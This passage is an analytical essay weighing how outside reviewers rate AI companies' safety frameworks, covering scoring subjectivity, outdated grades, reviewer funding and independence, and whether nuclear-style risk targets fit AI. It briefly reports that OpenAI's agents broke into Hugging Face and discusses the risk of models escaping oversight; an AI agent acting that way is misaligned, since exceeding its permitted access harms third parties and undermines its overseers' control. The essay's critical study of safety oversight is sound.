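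Reading more kinds of evidence only partly solves the problem. The Future of Life Institute can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It admits that it can't easily tell poor practice from poor disclosure, so an unusually secretive company may look worse than it is. It also chose its indicators partly by what companies disclose, so practices that nearly all companies keep secret, such as investment in protecting models from theft, don't affect the grades.

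### Subjective scales and old scores

SaferAI's researchers concede that reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. They discussed the scores until few disagreements remained, so the published scores don't show how far apart the researchers were at first. The institute instead averages separate grades but keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't see the spread there either.

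AI Lab Watch is the most open about this weakness. Stein-Perlman describes its scores and weights as "largely judgment calls". In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) was not entirely happy with the numbers and regarded the site mainly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why the site then had so many numbers, Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than any existing substitute. Another reader asked what a score of 37% meant. That is a fair question about SaferAI's totals too, because nothing defines what an average of 65 marks means.

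Scores also go out of date. Stein-Perlman last updated AI Lab Watch on 15 September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, so Meta's 1% for risk assessment does not reflect the much fuller tests it reported for Muse Spark in 2026. The 21% and 20% in SaferAI's paper are for earlier versions of frameworks that both companies revised in April 2026. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its latest index on 3 June, two months before OpenAI's early warnings about Astra.

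### The reviewers' independence

SaferAI's main funders at the time of its first ratings were the non-profit Founders Pledge and the investor Jaan Tallinn, according to *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*. Its most direct tie to a company it rates is with G42, whose framework it helped to write. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in two footnotes, one beside the sentence that reports G42's third place. They don't say there whether G42 paid SaferAI or which passages SaferAI worked on. Even if the researchers scored G42 fairly, a company advised by the people who wrote a checklist is likely to do better on it.

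METR, which offers to help developers write frameworks, has ties to more companies. It gives no scores, so it has less opportunity to favour anyone. It reports that nine policies contain conditions for halting deployment, and readers can check this against the passages it quotes. Its choice of headings still matters. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), an example policy based on the European code, has a section on risk identification, but METR's comparison of real policies has no such heading.

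The Future of Life Institute is openly a campaigning organisation. According to *AI firms 'unprepared' for dangers of building human-level systems, report warns*, an "unconditional" donation from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Vitalik Buterin allows it to operate independently, so it does not rely on AI companies for money. But *AI 'less regulated than sandwiches'* (Davies, 2025) reports that the institute organised a petition in October 2025 calling on companies to slow their pursuit of superintelligence. Two of the institute's indicators are whether a company has endorsed that petition and whether it answered the institute's survey. Both count towards the information-sharing grade, so they can affect a company's overall grade but not its grades for frameworks or testing.

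The institute says it chose panelists without conflicts of interest, and that panel awards the grades rather than the institute's staff. But several panelists have taken public positions on AI risk. Sneha Revanur, for example, leads Encode, a group that campaigns for regulation. A panel with different views might have been more lenient, though that doesn't make the grades wrong.

Reviewers criticise Google DeepMind and OpenAI for paying their outside testers, so readers can reasonably ask about the reviewers' own finances. AVERI, an organisation that audited Google DeepMind, has disclosed more about its finances than SaferAI has in its footnotes. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes AVERI's Miles Brundage as saying that AVERI took no compensation for the audit. AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but accepts credits for using several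 companies' models, including Google DeepMind's.

### Why agreement between the reviewers proves less than it seems

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute published their ratings on the same day in July 2025, and Semafor reported that the two analyses aligned. The five companies covered by both SaferAI's paper and the institute's 2026 framework grades also rank in the same order, except that Meta and Google DeepMind swap places.

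The panel's agreement with SaferAI suggests that SaferAI judged its evidence sensibly, but it gives little reason to think that the evidence was complete or that the indicators were the right ones. The institute used SaferAI's indicators, and SaferAI supplied the underlying evidence. If SaferAI's researchers had overlooked a passage in xAI's framework, the panel could easily have overlooked it too. The agreement would be strong evidence if each team had gathered its own material and devised its own criteria.

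The institute also uses AI Lab Watch's tracking of safety research for another part of its index, so those two reviewers' preference for Google DeepMind over Meta isn't fully independent either. Some of the same people also work together elsewhere. Robert Trager, who joined the institute's panel in 2026, and researchers from SaferAI co-wrote the paper on open problems by Ziosi and colleagues. The institute's grades for testing are better independent evidence, because they draw on system cards that SaferAI left out.

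### Whether the standard fits AI

Campos argues that nuclear power, aviation and biosafety differ greatly but manage risk on similar principles. This is persuasive for governance, because an AI company can appoint a senior risk officer and an internal auditor without solving any scientific problem. Yet only Anthropic documents a position similar to a risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies score 0% for internal audit.

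The other industries' numbers are much harder to borrow. Stuart Russell, one of the institute's panelists, wants proof that companies can reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, which he says is in line with the requirements for nuclear reactors. Nuclear engineers can build such estimates from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, but nobody has comparable rates for the ways a model might escape oversight. Experience alone couldn't supply the proof, since supporting the claim with 95% confidence would take about 300 million accident-free years of operation. Russell's demand is still a fair challenge to companies that, he says, admit the risk could be as high as one in three. But a low mark for lacking a precise estimate is a weaker criticism than one for lacking an auditor.

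No one has shown that a higher score means a safer company. Stelling and colleagues explicitly assume this link when they discuss the benefits of reaching the peer ceiling. OpenAI received their highest mark for risk identification, but its agents still broke into Hugging Face. One incident is weak evidence against the link, particularly because companies with more capable models have more opportunities to cause harm. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) sensibly recommends using the institute's index to compare how companies govern themselves, and warns that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs.

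SaferAI expects companies to justify omitting any of its four main risks, but it does not seem to offer the same kind of justification for its own omission of surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. The best defence of its list is that the European code requires companies to address the same four risks, though the code's drafters could read much of the same research and company frameworks, so the two lists may not be independent. A reviewer's omission is less serious than a developer's, because reviewers don't release models. But companies may write their frameworks to suit the checklist, so SaferAI ought to publish its reasons for stopping at four.

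### Developers' replies and the effect of the ratings

Google DeepMind replied most directly to the July 2025 ratings, telling TIME that the two reports "don't take into account all of Google DeepMind's AI safety efforts", or all of the industry's benchmarks. This is a fair objection to SaferAI's narrow scope, but the institute considered far more evidence and still gave the company a C-. Google DeepMind also did not address Campos's complaint that it lacked firm commitments.

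Replies to the institute's December 2025 index were more general. Davies contacted all eight companies, and only two responded. OpenAI said that it rigorously tested its models both internally and with independent experts, and Google DeepMind described its approach as "rigorous, science-led". Neither disputed a particular grade or explained why its framework covered some risks and omitted others. Mistral did later criticise the method, objecting that the index penalises open models, according to Axios.

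Reviewers hope that publicity will push companies to improve, and Stelling and colleagues cite research from other settings in which it has. But there is no direct evidence that a public rating has led any AI company to add a risk to its framework. The suggestive cases all have other explanations:

- xAI scored zero in October 2024, when Campos hoped it would publish something within six months. It released a draft framework in February 2025, but it had already promised one at the Seoul summit.
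- Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation two months after SaferAI's July 2025 ratings. The European code, which requires companies to address manipulation, had also come out that July.

In December 2025, the institute advised xAI to cover more kinds of risk in its framework. The institute's next edition still urged xAI to broaden its tests for dangerous abilities, for example to cover AI research. G42 did refine its list of risks with help from METR and SaferAI, but they acted as advisers, not raters.

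SaferAI published a suggestion for each of its 780 marks, which would allow a better test of its influence. Researchers could check whether companies' later frameworks adopt the suggested changes more often than comparable changes it did not suggest. They would also need to separate SaferAI's influence from that of new laws, which now require many of the same things.
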